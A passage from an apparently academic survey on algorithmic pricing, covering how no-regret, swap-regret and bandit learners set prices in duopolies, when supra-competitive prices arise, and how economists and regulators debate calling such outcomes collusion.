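Ahunbay and Bichler noticed that both kinds of learning behave differently when two bidders are tied for strongest than when three or more are. With three or more, mean-based learners converge in the last iterate, and every semicoarse equilibrium consists of Nash equilibria. With two, mean-based learners are guaranteed to converge only in time average, and the semicoarse equilibria include far from competitive outcomes that disappear when the grid changes slightly.

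They conjecture that the two sets of guarantees are related, but they do not prove it and say they can only speculate about how. The semicoarse tests are specific to projected gradient ascent, and Ahunbay and Bichler do not expect multiplicative weights, for example, to pass them in general. A proof would need a way to translate one kind of guarantee into the other.

On an equally spaced grid, the coincidence arises because undercutting by one step from a tie two steps above cost leaves profit unchanged, as does the lottery in the gradient learners' test. If profit is strictly concave, both deviations are profitable, and mean-based learners then converge in the last iterate to the lowest price.

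On other grids, mean-based learners can converge in the last iterate even though some semicoarse equilibria are not competitive. Suppose two firms have no costs, face fixed demand and choose from the prices 0.1, 0.19 and 0.37. Each price is slightly less than twice the one below, so undercutting always pays. Elimination leaves only 0.1, and mean-based firms converge to it in the last iterate. But if both firms repeat the cycle 0.1, 0.19, 0.37, each earns 0.33 over three rounds, while the best set or cycle replacement earns only 0.29. The cycle is therefore a semicoarse equilibrium, with an average price of 0.22, and it remains one after small changes in the grid. Any exact version of the conjecture would thus have to take the spacing of prices into account.

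## When one firm has the lowest cost

Most of the convergence results so far assume that at least two firms share the lowest cost. Suppose instead that there are two firms with costs $c_1 < c_2$. The textbook prediction is that the low-cost firm serves the whole market at $c_2$ or just below it, because the high-cost firm could profitably undercut any higher price. If $c_2$ is above the low-cost firm's monopoly price, the low-cost firm charges the monopoly price.

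### Equilibria below the dear firm's cost

The textbook price is the highest of many equilibrium prices. Suppose demand is fixed, prices are in hundredths, $c_1=0$ and $c_2=1$. If the low-cost firm posts 0.79 and the high-cost firm posts 0.80, the low-cost firm earns 0.79. It would earn 0.40 by matching 0.80 and nothing at any higher price. The high-cost firm sells nothing, so it loses nothing by posting a price below its cost. It would make a loss if it cut its price to 0.79 or less, and would still earn zero at a higher price. Neither firm can gain by changing its price, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

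The same argument applies at any transaction price from 0.01 to 0.99, as long as the higher-cost firm sets its price one grid step above the lower-cost firm's. With $c_2=0.5$, the equilibrium prices range from 0.01 to 0.50.

In these equilibria, the high-cost firm takes a pointless risk. If the low-cost firm ever charged more than 0.80, the high-cost firm would have to sell at a loss, which it could avoid by charging 1. Kolumbus and Nisan, as well as Deng et al., exclude such behaviour with an assumption that, in pricing terms, forbids prices below cost.

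Kolumbus and Nisan need this restriction for their theorem that, if two mean-based learners converge, the low-cost firm sells at a price near $c_2$. Their proof rules out a price only if another earns more against the prices the rival uses. If the low-cost firm always posts 0.79, the high-cost firm can't earn more at any other price than at 0.80. Without the restriction, two mean-based learners could therefore stay at 0.79 and 0.80 forever. Maiti and colleagues let firms post any price on the grid, so these low equilibria are possible in their results.

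### High prices under low external regret

Maiti and colleagues prove that two firms with different costs can have a CCE in which each earns a constant fraction of its own monopoly profit, no matter how fine the price grid is. The theorem covers demand functions including fixed demand, linear demand, $1-p^2$ and $e^{-p}$. It requires that the higher-cost firm's monopoly profit is not too small compared with the lower-cost firm's, and that the lower-cost firm can earn a reasonable profit at some price below $c_2$.

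In this construction, the low-cost firm nearly always sells at a price far below $c_2$, while the high-cost firm posts a price one grid step higher. In the remaining rounds, both firms post the same high random price, as in the construction for equal costs. The low-cost firm can't do better with any fixed price, because a low price earns little and a high price sells only in the rare rounds when both firms post high prices. The guaranteed profits are tiny. With fixed demand, $c_1=0$ and $c_2=0.5$, the proof guarantees the high-cost firm about 0.06 per cent of its monopoly profit.

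The firms can earn far more. Take the best distribution for two equal firms with fixed demand, where the price is at least $p$ with probability $1/(ep)$. Let the cheap firm make the sale whenever this price is below 1, and the dear firm whenever it equals 1. The firm that is not meant to sell posts one step more than the other. On a very fine grid, the cheap firm then earns

$$\int_{1/e}^{1}p\cdot\frac{1}{e\,p^2}\,dp=\frac1e,$$

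and no fixed price would earn it more. The dear firm earns $(1-c_2)/e$, while a fixed price $p$ would earn it $(p-c_2)/(ep)$, which is never higher. Each firm therefore gets 37 per cent of its own monopoly profit, whatever the value of $c_2$, and customers pay 0.74 on average.

No CCE is better for the higher-cost firm. If the lower-cost firm earns $U_1$, the average price is at most $U_1(1+\ln(1/U_1))$, the same bound as when costs are equal. The higher-cost firm's revenue is therefore at most $U_1\ln(1/U_1)$, which never exceeds $1/e$, and its costs take up at least a fraction $c_2$ of that revenue.

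A different CCE is best for the lower-cost firm. In this CCE, the common price is at least $p$ with probability $U_2/(p-c_2)$, where $U_2$ is the higher-cost firm's profit. The higher-cost firm again sells only at the top price. The table shows each firm's profit as a share of its own monopoly profit.

| Dear firm's cost | Best CCE for the cheap firm: cheap / dear | Best CCE for the dear firm: cheap / dear |
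|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% / 37% | 37% / 37% |
| 0.25 | 45% / 26% | 37% / 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% / 14% | 37% / 37% |
| 0.75 | 75% / 2% | 37% / 37% |

Maiti and colleagues found the same pattern numerically on a grid of 100 prices. In the best CCE for the low-cost firm, its share rises with $c_2$ and the high-cost firm's share falls. In the best CCE for the high-cost firm, both shares stay roughly constant until $c_2$ is close to 1. The second result surprised them, and it depends on the high-cost firm pricing below its own cost. With $c_2=0.5$, the low-cost firm could always earn about 0.5 if its rival never posted less than 0.5. It earns only 0.37 because the rival does so in about a quarter of rounds.

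### No profit for the dear firm under low swap regret

If both firms have no swap regret, the higher-cost firm makes no profit in the long run. Maiti and colleagues prove that its profit is zero in every correlated equilibrium if the firms' costs differ by more than one grid step. Their result holds for any demand function that never increases with price. Jann and Schottmüller had already shown this for continuous prices.

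The same argument as for equal costs shows that the low-cost firm posts at most two steps above $c_2$. If it posted one or two steps above $c_2$, the high-cost firm would match or undercut it, leaving the low-cost firm with at most half the market. By cutting its price to $c_2$, the low-cost firm would win the whole market and lower its margin by at most two steps. This is more profitable if the costs are at least three steps apart, and a similar comparison covers a gap of two steps. The low-cost firm therefore never posts a price above $c_2$, so the high-cost firm cannot sell at a profit.

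The result fails when the firms' costs differ by only one price step. Suppose the costs are 0.49 and 0.50, and both firms charge 0.51 and split a fixed demand of one unit equally. The lower-cost firm earns 0.01, the same as it would earn by undercutting to 0.50, and the higher-cost firm earns 0.005. Neither can gain by changing its price. Deng and colleagues list the corresponding equilibrium for auctions.

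The theorem also means that customers never pay more than $c_2$ in a CE. They may pay much less, because every Nash equilibrium is a CE and some Nash equilibria have much lower prices. The low-cost firm's profit can therefore be anything from almost nothing to about $c_2$.

### When only one firm has low swap regret

Maiti and colleagues show that, as with equal costs, both firms can earn a constant share of their monopoly profits even if one has no swap regret and the other meets only the weaker standard of no external regret. This holds whichever firm meets the stricter standard. However, their examples reuse the equal-cost construction with a tiny cost difference. The lower-cost firm has no costs, and the other firm's cost is about a millionth of the top price.

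For larger differences, it matters which firm has no swap regret. Suppose first that it is the cheap firm, with $c_1=0$, fixed demand and a very fine grid. When this firm posts $x$ and earns $a$ on average, the dear firm can charge more than a lower price $y$ with probability at most $a/y$. Otherwise the cheap firm would gain by replacing $x$ with $y$. Within this limit, the dear firm can earn at most $xe^{c_2/x-1}-c_2$ in those rounds. Because the dear firm has no external regret, the cheap firm can charge more than $p$ with probability at most $U_2/(p-c_2)$. Combining the two limits gives

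$$U_2\;\leq\;U_2\int_{c_2}^{1}\frac{e^{c_2/p-1}}{p}\,dp .$$

When $c_2$ is above about 0.20, the integral is less than one, so the higher-cost firm earns nothing. When $c_2=0.1$, it can still earn 0.09, or 10 per cent of its monopoly profit.

If the higher-cost firm is the one with no swap regret, it can profit whenever its cost is below 1. With $c_2=0.5$, for example, it can post a price of at least $p$ with probability $0.544/p$. When it posts $x$, the lower-cost firm usually undercuts it, by varying amounts, but lets it make the sale with probability $e^{-x/(x-0.5)}$. This probability is 14 per cent when $x$ is 1 and almost zero when $x$ is close to 0.544. The higher-cost firm earns 0.044, about 9 per cent of its monopoly profit, and the lower-cost firm earns 0.544, both more than in the textbook outcome.

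### Which price swap-regret learners reach

Theory allows a wide range of prices when both firms have no swap regret, so Maiti and colleagues ran simulations to find out which prices the firms reach. They used fixed demand and a grid of 100 prices, and set the lower-cost firm's cost to zero. Both firms used Blum and Mansour's method with exponential weights and full feedback. The simulations used 100 random seeds and ran for 10 million rounds with each.

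With $c_2=0.5$, the most frequent transaction price was close to 0.5, as the textbook predicts. With $c_2=1$, it was about 0.8, well below the textbook price of 0.99 or 1. It also depended on the firms' learning rates, or step sizes:

| Firms' learning rates, with $c_2=1$ | Most frequent transaction price |
|---|---|
| Equal | About 0.8 |
| Higher for the cheap firm | About 0.7 |
| Higher for the dear firm | About 0.9 |

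Maiti and colleagues explain this by how fast each firm learns relative to the other. If the lowest-cost firm learns faster, it starts undercutting earlier, which pulls the price down. If a higher-cost firm learns faster, it moves sooner to high prices to avoid selling at a loss, which lets the lowest-cost firm charge more.

Regret matching gave similar results. To slow one firm here, Maiti and colleagues made it repeat each price for 20 rounds before updating. The most frequent price was about 0.8 when neither firm was slowed, 0.9 when the lower-cost firm was slowed and 0.7 when the higher-cost firm was. Regret matching followed noticeably different paths from run to run, which they attribute partly to its sensitivity to early random fluctuations. The exponential-weights learners followed similar paths across seeds.

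The race matters because the dear firm stops learning once it stops selling. If the cheap firm settles at a price $p$, every higher price earns the dear firm zero, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. Maiti and colleagues argue that it then spreads its posts evenly between $p$ and 1. A cheap firm that raises its price to $y$ would sell with probability $(1-y)/(1-p)$ and earn

$$\frac{y(1-y)}{1-p}.$$

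This is highest at $y=0.5$. At a price of 0.4, the low-cost firm earns 0.40 and could earn 0.417 by raising its price to 0.5, so prices below 0.5 do not last. At 0.8, charging more would reduce its profit.

With $c_2=0.5$, a CE also rules out prices above 0.5, which leaves only prices close to 0.5. With $c_2=1$, this calculation allows any price from 0.5 up. Maiti and colleagues put the lower limit at roughly two thirds but do not show how they obtain it. A cost of 1 is an extreme case, since the high-cost firm can never make a profit and would normally leave the market. But the calculation leaves a range of possible prices whenever $c_2$ is clearly above 0.5, so learning rates could matter in less extreme markets too.

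### Why the gradient theorems need two cheapest firms

Ahunbay and Bichler's proof for gradient learners depends on how much the lowest-cost firms gain in total when each replaces its price with a lottery over lower prices. In the earlier example with demand $1-p$ and steps of 0.1, two firms with zero costs gain 0.067 together when the lowest price is 0.4 and the lottery covers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A single lowest-cost firm earns the whole 0.24 at that price and would earn only 0.153 from the lottery, a loss of 0.087. Below the monopoly price, every such deviation loses money for a single lowest-cost firm, so the weights in the proof cannot make the sum positive.

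Above $c_2$, the dear firm also has a reason to undercut, but the proof does not use it.

A theorem for the case of one lowest-cost firm would also have to predict a different outcome. If two gradient learners with costs of 0 and 1 start at prices of 0.79 and 0.80, respectively, neither ever changes its price. The low-cost firm is already at its best price, and the high-cost firm earns zero at 0.80 and at every higher price. Gradient learning therefore cannot always lead to the textbook price unless firms are barred from pricing below cost.

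If the algorithms guarantee only low external regret and demand is fixed, Feldman, Lucier and Nisan's lower bound on auction revenue implies that the average transaction price is at most $1-0.26(1-c_2)$, or 0.87 when $c_2=0.5$. Deng and colleagues' example with one strongest bidder rules out a general theorem that mean-based learners converge to Nash equilibrium.

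## When one firm learns and its rival optimises against it

Two firms with equal costs end up pricing near cost if both have low swap regret or both use mean-based algorithms. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study the case where only one firm learns and the other looks for the policy that earns it the most against that learner. Prices then stay at a constant fraction of the monopoly price, and both firms profit.

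In their model, two firms without costs face fixed demand and choose prices from the grid $\{1/k,\ldots,1\}$, with $k$ at least 20. The first firm, the learner, deploys an algorithm with no external regret. The second, the optimiser, then chooses its own algorithm, which can be any rule that turns the history of play into a probability distribution over prices. The simplest rules are static, meaning that the optimiser draws its price from the same distribution in every round.

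Against a static rival, the expected profit from any given price is the same in every round. A learner whose regret vanishes must therefore post a best reply in almost all rounds. The optimiser can anticipate that reply when it chooses its price distribution. This is a Stackelberg problem, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds.

### A worked example

Suppose the grid is very fine and the optimiser draws its price $X$ from the distribution that gave the best CCE:

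$$\Pr(X\geq p)=\frac{B}{p}\qquad\text{for } B\leq p\leq 1.$$

As before, every fixed price from $B$ up to just under 1 earns the learner $B$. If the optimiser posts 1 slightly more often than the formula requires, the highest of these prices becomes the learner's best reply. The learner then posts just under 1, sells only when the optimiser posts 1, and earns about $B$. The optimiser sells in all other rounds and earns

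$$\int_B^1 x\cdot\frac{B}{x^2}\,dx=B\ln\frac{1}{B}.$$

| $B$ | Learner's profit | Optimiser's profit | Average transaction price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The optimiser earns most at $B=1/e\approx0.37$, where the learner earns the same amount. Both firms also earn this much in the best CCE, but there they had to raise and lower their prices together. Here the learner's price hardly moves, and the optimiser draws its prices independently of it.

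Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the optimiser's best static distribution for grids of up to 200 prices. Each firm earned about $(k-1)/(ek)$, or 0.364 with 100 prices. On the 100-price grid, the learner is indifferent between all prices from 0.36 to 0.98, and if the optimiser puts very slightly more weight on 0.99, the learner's best reply is 0.98. This matches the worked example, apart from the effect of the grid.

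They leave open a proof for every grid size, but the earlier limit on CCE prices shows that the optimiser cannot do better on a very fine grid. If the learner has no regret and earns $U$ on average, the average transaction price is at most $U(1+\ln(1/U))$. The optimiser therefore earns at most $U\ln(1/U)$ on average, which is never more than $1/e$. This limit applies to every policy the optimiser could use, including those that react to the learner's prices.

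The policy can work even when the learner's regret is not tiny. Suppose regret is 0.01 per round on a grid of 100 prices, and the optimiser draws its price from the distribution above in 88 per cent of rounds and posts a price of 1 in the rest. Low prices then cost the learner enough that it can rarely post them, and the optimiser earns at least 0.27 per round.

### What the theorems guarantee

The optimiser needs to do very little for the general theorems to apply. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues first show that it earns at least 6/625 per round, about 0.01, by choosing every price on the grid with equal probability. Its actual profit is much higher. On a fine grid, the learner's best reply to uniformly random prices is 0.5, so the learner earns 0.25 per round and the optimiser 0.125.

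They then show that the learner shares in the profit. If the optimiser earns $c$ per round by any method, the learner earns at least $c^2/8$. To average $c$, the optimiser must post $c/2$ or more in at least a share $c/2$ of rounds. A fixed price of $c/2$ would win or tie all those rounds and earn at least

$$\frac12\cdot\frac c2\cdot\frac c2=\frac{c^2}{8},$$

and a learner without regret does at least as well as any fixed price.

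Together, the two results show that if the optimiser does no worse than random pricing, both firms earn a constant share of the monopoly profit, however fine the grid. The paper's constants guarantee an average price of only about 1 per cent of the monopoly level, although it describes the resulting prices as near that level. Under the sharper limit $U\ln(1/U)$, an optimiser that earns at least 0.125 on a fine grid leaves the learner at least 0.038, so customers pay at least 0.16 on average. The best optimiser achieves the price of 0.74.

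The results also hold under a form of smooth demand in which the firm with the higher price keeps some customers. Random pricing then earns the optimiser at least 1/128 per round, no matter how sensitive customers are to price differences. But if customers are not very sensitive, equilibrium prices are high anyway, so high prices are evidence of a departure from competition only when a small discount attracts most of the market.

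### Choosing an algorithm

The outcome does not depend on one firm moving first. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a no-swap-regret learner and an optimiser that plays the best static price distribution form an approximate Nash equilibrium in the choice of algorithms. Neither firm could gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to another algorithm.

The learner earns almost as much as the best fixed price would, and no strategy beats that price against a static rival. For the optimiser, the proof uses a 2019 theorem by Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan. In any finite game, an algorithm playing against a learner with no swap regret can't earn more in the long run than a leader could earn by committing to one distribution. In this pricing game, on a very fine grid, the learner only needs to have no external regret, because the limit of $1/e$ applies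 to every such learner.

The table compares a firm's profit from learning with its profit from drawing random prices with $B=1/e$, again on a very fine grid. The learners have no swap regret.

| Firm's policy | Rival learns | Rival draws random prices |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | About 0 | 0.37 |
| Draw random prices | 0.37 | 0.30 |

If both firms learn, either can raise its profit from almost nothing to 0.37 by switching to random prices. Either firm also gains by switching to learning when both draw random prices, so the only stable pairs have one firm that learns and one that prices at random. This weakens the case for expecting competitive prices from learning algorithms, because a firm that chooses its software for long-run profit has a reason not to use a learning algorithm if its rival does.

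### Why there is no threat and no contradiction

The optimiser cannot threaten the learner, because its prices do not depend on what the learner does. But if the optimiser cut its prices, the learner would soon cut its own, which makes undercutting unprofitable in the long run, much as a punishment would. The learner would do so only because lower prices had begun to earn it more, and it would never take a loss to deter its rival.

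Arunachaleswaran and colleagues contrast this with a policy that contains a threat. The leader posts one step below 1 for about half the game, while the follower must post 1 and so sells nothing. They then swap prices. If the follower cuts its price during the first half, the leader posts the lowest price on the grid for the rest of the game. A follower that looks ahead complies, and customers pay almost the full monopoly price throughout.

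High prices against a single learner are also consistent with the theorems on two learners, because the optimiser has high regret. The learner posts just under 1 in almost every round, so the optimiser could have earned nearly 1 per round by posting a slightly lower fixed price. It earned 0.37, so its external regret was about 0.63 per round. But regret is calculated with the learner's past prices held fixed. If the optimiser had actually posted that lower price throughout, the learner would have undercut it and taken the market, so the optimiser forgoes the immediate gain to keep the learner's price high.

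### What further competitors change

Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, extend the analysis to $N$ firms. The firms initially use AI agents that play an equilibrium of the repeated game, possibly at the monopoly price. One firm then switches to setting prices by hand, which they model as a no-regret strategy, while the other firms' agents keep their original strategies.

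If this seller previously earned the lowest profit, that profit was at most $1/N$. The original strategies formed an equilibrium, so switching cannot pay, and the seller still earns at most about $1/N$ afterwards. Its low regret then limits how often all its rivals can charge high prices, exactly as in the duopoly. With $U=1/N$, the average transaction price is at most

$$\frac{1+\ln N}{N},$$

or 0.85 with two firms, 0.52 with five, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. For any firm that earned no more than the median profit, the limit is the same up to a constant factor.

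An equilibrium that reaches this limit uses the distribution $B/p$ as a threat. All firms post 1 until one deviates. A designated rival then draws its prices from the distribution with $B$ just below $1/N$ for the rest of the game, while the others continue to post 1. With two firms, the price after the switch is 0.85, higher than the 0.74 an optimiser would choose, because the rival chose its distribution to deter deviation rather than to maximise its own profit afterwards.

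The result is restricted to less profitable firms because it can fail for the most profitable one. With three or more firms, Collina and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which one favoured firm always posts one step below 1 and makes every sale. The others post 1 and threaten to charge 0 if any of them undercuts. If the favoured firm switches to a no-regret strategy, it keeps selling just below 1 and the price hardly changes. Collina and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators may learn more by auditing low-profit firms than by focusing on the most profitable ones.

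If $M\geq2$ firms in the market are no-regret learners, the average price is at most about $M/e^{M-1}$, whatever the other firms do. The same bound holds in a market of only $M$ firms that all have no external regret.

The protection a single learner provides can disappear if its rivals adapt to it. Collina and colleagues show that the other agents can then reach a new equilibrium with a price close to 1. They state this result for any number of firms from two upwards, but it can hold only for three or more. With two firms, the only rival is the optimiser from the worked example, which can earn its best profit of 0.37 only if the average price is about 0.74. With more firms, the rivals can use threats to keep one another at a price of 1 while the learner undercuts them all, as in the equilibrium with a favoured firm. The rivals then earn nothing, so it is not obvious why they would settle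 on this arrangement.

### Whether to call it collusion

Harrington's *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) argues that collusion by software that chooses its pricing rules without human intervention does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anti-competitive agreements. It proposes a way to make such conduct unlawful. Harrington defines firms as colluding when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to high prices and punish it for departing from them. Emilio Calvano and colleagues, who found such reward-and-punishment schemes in simulations of Q-learning, defended the definition in 2020. They argued that these schemes make high prices an equilibrium, whereas high prices without them may merely reflect a failure to optimise.

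Arunachaleswaran and colleagues present their result as a counterexample to this reasoning. Both firms optimise successfully and neither makes threats, yet prices are high. They attribute the high prices to commitment, since a firm that deploys an algorithm binds itself to that algorithm's responses for a time. They suggest widening the definition to include such cases.

Ibrahim Abada and colleagues argued in 2024 that high prices harm consumers whichever strategy or algorithm produces them. Their broader, outcome-based definition of algorithmic collusion covers persistent supra-competitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce without being designed to do so. Bichler and colleagues adopt this definition. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) treats the phenomenon as a form of tacit collusion, which the OECD describes as coordination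 that competitors sustain without an agreement by recognising their mutual dependence.

The condition about design makes the optimiser a borderline case. Although customers would pay the same prices either way, the outcome would count as algorithmic collusion if the optimiser's software found the distribution $B/p$ by searching for profitable policies, but arguably not if a manager worked it out on paper and programmed it in.

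Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, rejects the label for a different reason, arguing that collusion requires at least two complicit parties and that here only the optimiser behaves non-competitively. The learner faces what looks like a fixed demand curve and finds the best price on it, as any pricing algorithm should be expected to do. A workable definition of collusion must leave a firm some reasonable way to avoid it, and a learner that already responds optimally to its market has no better option. Hartline, Long and Zhang's *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) likewise proposes a standard that a seller can meet whatever its rivals do.

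Hartline also denies that the optimiser's conduct is reasonable. Economists define competitive prices by the equilibria of the one-shot game, and the optimiser's strategy makes sense only as part of the repeated game. Hartline holds that regulation has to prevent optimisation over the repeated game if prices are to be competitive.

Hartline's argument is convincing about the learner, which could not have earned more at any other price. But it does not make the outcome harmless, and it leaves a gap in enforcement, because a rule against agreements would not cover a seller acting alone. The choice of definition also affects what investigators look for. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that Harrington favours examining an algorithm's code as well as testing its behaviour, while Hartline and coauthors propose a statistical test of its output. Investigators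 who searched the optimiser's code for punishments would find only a fixed list of probabilities.

Hartline and colleagues point out that the optimiser would fail their audit of swap regret. In the worked example, its swap regret is at least 0.63 per round, while the learner would pass. But a seller that posted uniformly random prices out of ignorance would also fail, with a regret of at least 0.375 against a learner that had settled at 0.5. Hartline and colleagues accept that a regulator may struggle to distinguish manipulation from naive pricing, and conclude that rules must cover both, which may be difficult in practice.

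## Bandit algorithms in simulated markets

Sellers who see only their own profits can use bandit algorithms, but the convergence theorems do not cover several common ones, including UCB, Thompson sampling and Exp3 with fixed exploration. Researchers have therefore simulated these algorithms against one another, mostly in markets with smooth demand.

### Linear and logit demand

Under linear demand, firm $i$ sells

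$$d_i(p)=\alpha-\beta p_i+\frac{\gamma}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}p_j,\qquad \beta>\gamma>0.$$

A firm loses sales when it raises its own price and gains some when its rivals raise theirs, but its own price has the larger effect. Bichler and colleagues set $\alpha=0.48$, $\beta=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.6$, with no costs. If two firms both charge 0.40, each earns 0.144 and neither can gain by changing its price. At 0.80, the price that maximises their joint profit, each would earn 0.192, but either could then earn 0.256 by cutting its price to 0.55.

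Logit demand describes customers who each choose one product or buy nothing:

$$d_i(p)=\frac{e^{(a_i-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{a_0/\mu}+\sum_j e^{(a_j-p_j)/\mu}}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the quality of firm $i$'s product, $a_0$ is the appeal of buying nothing, and $\mu$ measures how different the products seem to customers. As $\mu$ approaches zero, everyone chooses the best value for money and demand becomes all-or-nothing. A common test case has two firms with costs of 1, $a_1=a_2=2$, $a_0=0$ and $\mu=0.25$. The Nash equilibrium price is about 1.47, and the price that maximizes joint profit is about 1.92. Each firm earns 0.22 when both charge the Nash price and 0.34 when both charge the joint-profit price.

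### What theory predicts under smooth demand

The game with linear demand is supermodular, meaning that a firm gains more (or loses less) from raising its price when its rival's price is higher. With logit demand, the same holds for the logarithm of profit, so the game is log-supermodular. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1990 that in such games, repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated prices leaves a range whose lowest and highest prices are both Nash equilibrium prices, so if there is only one equilibrium, no other price survives.

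All-or-nothing demand lacks this property. Suppose a firm raises its price from 0.3 to 0.5. If its rival charges 0.2, the firm's profit doesn't change, because it sells nothing at either price. If the rival charges 0.4, the firm loses the whole market.

In the linear example with prices from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, elimination takes three rounds. The first leaves the prices from 0.25 to 0.60, the second those from 0.35 to 0.45, and the third only 0.40. Mean-based learners therefore converge to 0.40. For logit demand, Bichler and colleagues find either one equilibrium or two neighbouring ones, depending on the grid.

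Linear demand also makes the pricing game a potential game. This means that a single function changes by exactly as much as a firm's profit whenever that firm alone changes its price. For two firms without costs, the function is

$$P(p_1,p_2)=\alpha(p_1+p_2)-\beta(p_1^2+p_2^2)+\gamma p_1p_2.$$

When either firm changes its price to raise its own profit, it also raises a function shared by both firms, called the potential. In the example, the potential is highest when both firms charge 0.40, well below the price that maximizes their joint profit. Johanne Cohen and colleagues proved in 2017 that bandit algorithms such as Exp3 converge to a Nash equilibrium in potential games.

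Low external regret is already enough to force competitive prices here. Bichler and colleagues searched for the CCE furthest from equilibrium on the grid 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 and found only prices near 0.40. A short calculation explains why. Let $x_i$ be the distance of firm $i$'s price from 0.40. If the firm had charged 0.40 instead, it would have gained $\beta x_i^2-\gamma x_1x_2$. Adding the gains of both firms gives

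$$\beta(x_1^2+x_2^2)-2\gamma x_1x_2\;\geq\;(\beta-\gamma)(x_1^2+x_2^2),$$

which is positive unless both firms charge 0.40. In a CCE, neither firm gains on average from this switch, so both must always charge 0.40. If each firm still has a regret of 0.001 per round, its price is typically within about 0.06 of 0.40. Any lasting high price in this market therefore means that at least one learner has regret that does not fade.

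No equally simple argument covers logit demand. The high-price coarse correlated equilibrium that Nisan and Zerah constructed for it relies on customers who buy at any price.

### Four algorithms in five duopolies

All four algorithms in the main experiments learn from the profits they have earned at each price:

- **Epsilon-greedy** usually posts the price with the highest average profit so far. In a fixed share of rounds, it picks a price at random.
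- **UCB**, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each price's average profit and posts the price with the highest total. The bonus is larger for prices it has tried less often, so it returns to neglected prices without needing chance.
- **Thompson sampling** keeps a bell-shaped distribution of plausible values for each price's average profit. It draws one value from each distribution and posts the price with the highest draw.
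- **Exp3** draws its price as exponential weights does, but from estimated profits. To correct for prices it rarely tries, it scales up each observation according to how unlikely it was to post that price.

Bichler and colleagues ran these algorithms in five duopolies, each with 21 equally spaced prices. The table shows the highest equilibrium price and the joint-profit price for each market, with two numbers where the firms' prices differ.

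| Demand | Firms' costs | Nash price | Joint-profit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, $1-p$ | 0 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Linear | 0 and 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Logit | 1 and 1 | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| Linear | 0 and 0.2 | 0.45 and 0.50 | 0.80 and 0.90 |
| Logit | 0.5 and 1 | 0.95 and 1.48 | 1.40 and 1.93 |

In the last market, the firm with the lower cost also has the lower quality, 1.5 instead of 2, so the difference between quality and cost is 1 for both firms. Apart from the grid, this is the third market with one firm's prices shifted down by 0.5, so only the fourth market tests firms that are really unequal.

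To compare markets, the experiments use a price-competition index:

$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{price}-\text{Nash price}}{\text{joint-profit price}-\text{Nash price}}.$$

The price index is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the price that maximizes joint profit. A similar index for profits can have a different value. If both firms charge 0.60 in the symmetric linear market, the price index is 0.5 but the profit index is 0.75, because profit changes little near its maximum.

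Each pairing ran for 250,000 rounds with ten random seeds, and the price index uses the median price of the last 1,000 rounds. Exp3, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling all ended close to the Nash price, whether they played copies of themselves or one another. In the symmetric linear market, Exp3 took roughly 50,000 rounds to get there, and Thompson sampling took fewer.

UCB charged high prices against a copy of itself under all three kinds of demand, and the effect was strongest under all-or-nothing demand. Against the other algorithms, its index was close to zero, with slightly high prices only against epsilon-greedy. In a further experiment, two different versions of UCB also kept prices noticeably above equilibrium.

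With UCB, some runs also ended at much higher prices than others, and prices jumped up and down throughout without settling at an agreed level. A firm that chose UCB hoping for high prices could not have predicted its profits.

### Why two copies of UCB behave differently

Suppose that the two firms with linear demand can charge only 0.40 or 0.80. A firm that charges 0.80 against a rival at 0.40 sells nothing, while its rival earns 0.24. If the rival charges 0.80 in a share $q$ of rounds, independently of what the firm does, the firm's average profits are

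$$0.144+0.096q\ \text{ at } 0.40\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.192q\ \text{ at } 0.80.$$

The lower price earns more for every value of $q$. But if the firms always try the two prices in the same rounds, each earns 0.144 whenever it charges 0.40 and 0.192 whenever it charges 0.80. Each firm's algorithm then estimates a higher profit for 0.80, because it doesn't account for the other firm changing its price at the same time.

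UCB is prone to this mistake because it makes almost no random choices. Two copies with the same experience calculate the same totals and post the same price, which gives them the same experience again. Epsilon-greedy, Exp3 and Thompson sampling make independent random choices, so each often tries a high price while its rival charges a low one.

The firms need not match perfectly. If both usually charge 0.40, trying 0.80 looks worthwhile if the rival also charges 0.80 in more than three quarters of those trials. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, UCB broke ties at random, and nothing else in those runs was random. Early ties could therefore determine how closely the two learners matched, which may explain why outcomes varied so much.

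This behaviour is consistent with the theorems about regret. When both firms charge 0.80, either firm would have earned 0.064 more per round by always charging 0.55, so both have large external regret. UCB guarantees low regret only if each price's profit comes from a fixed distribution, which is not the case when the rival is also learning. UCB also compares what each price earned in the rounds when the firm posted it, whereas the mean-based definition compares what each price would have earned in every round.

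Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai had drawn attention to this effect in 2021, using a variant of UCB in duopolies with linear demand. According to the survey by Bichler and colleagues, the two learners sometimes came to explore prices in a correlated way, which led to high prices. This happened only when the firms' observations of revenue contained little noise. In 2024, Connor Douglas, Foster Provost and Arun Sundararajan studied bandit algorithms in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and argued that deterministic learners such as UCB always learn to cooperate, while randomised ones such as epsilon-greedy never do.

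### Q-learning

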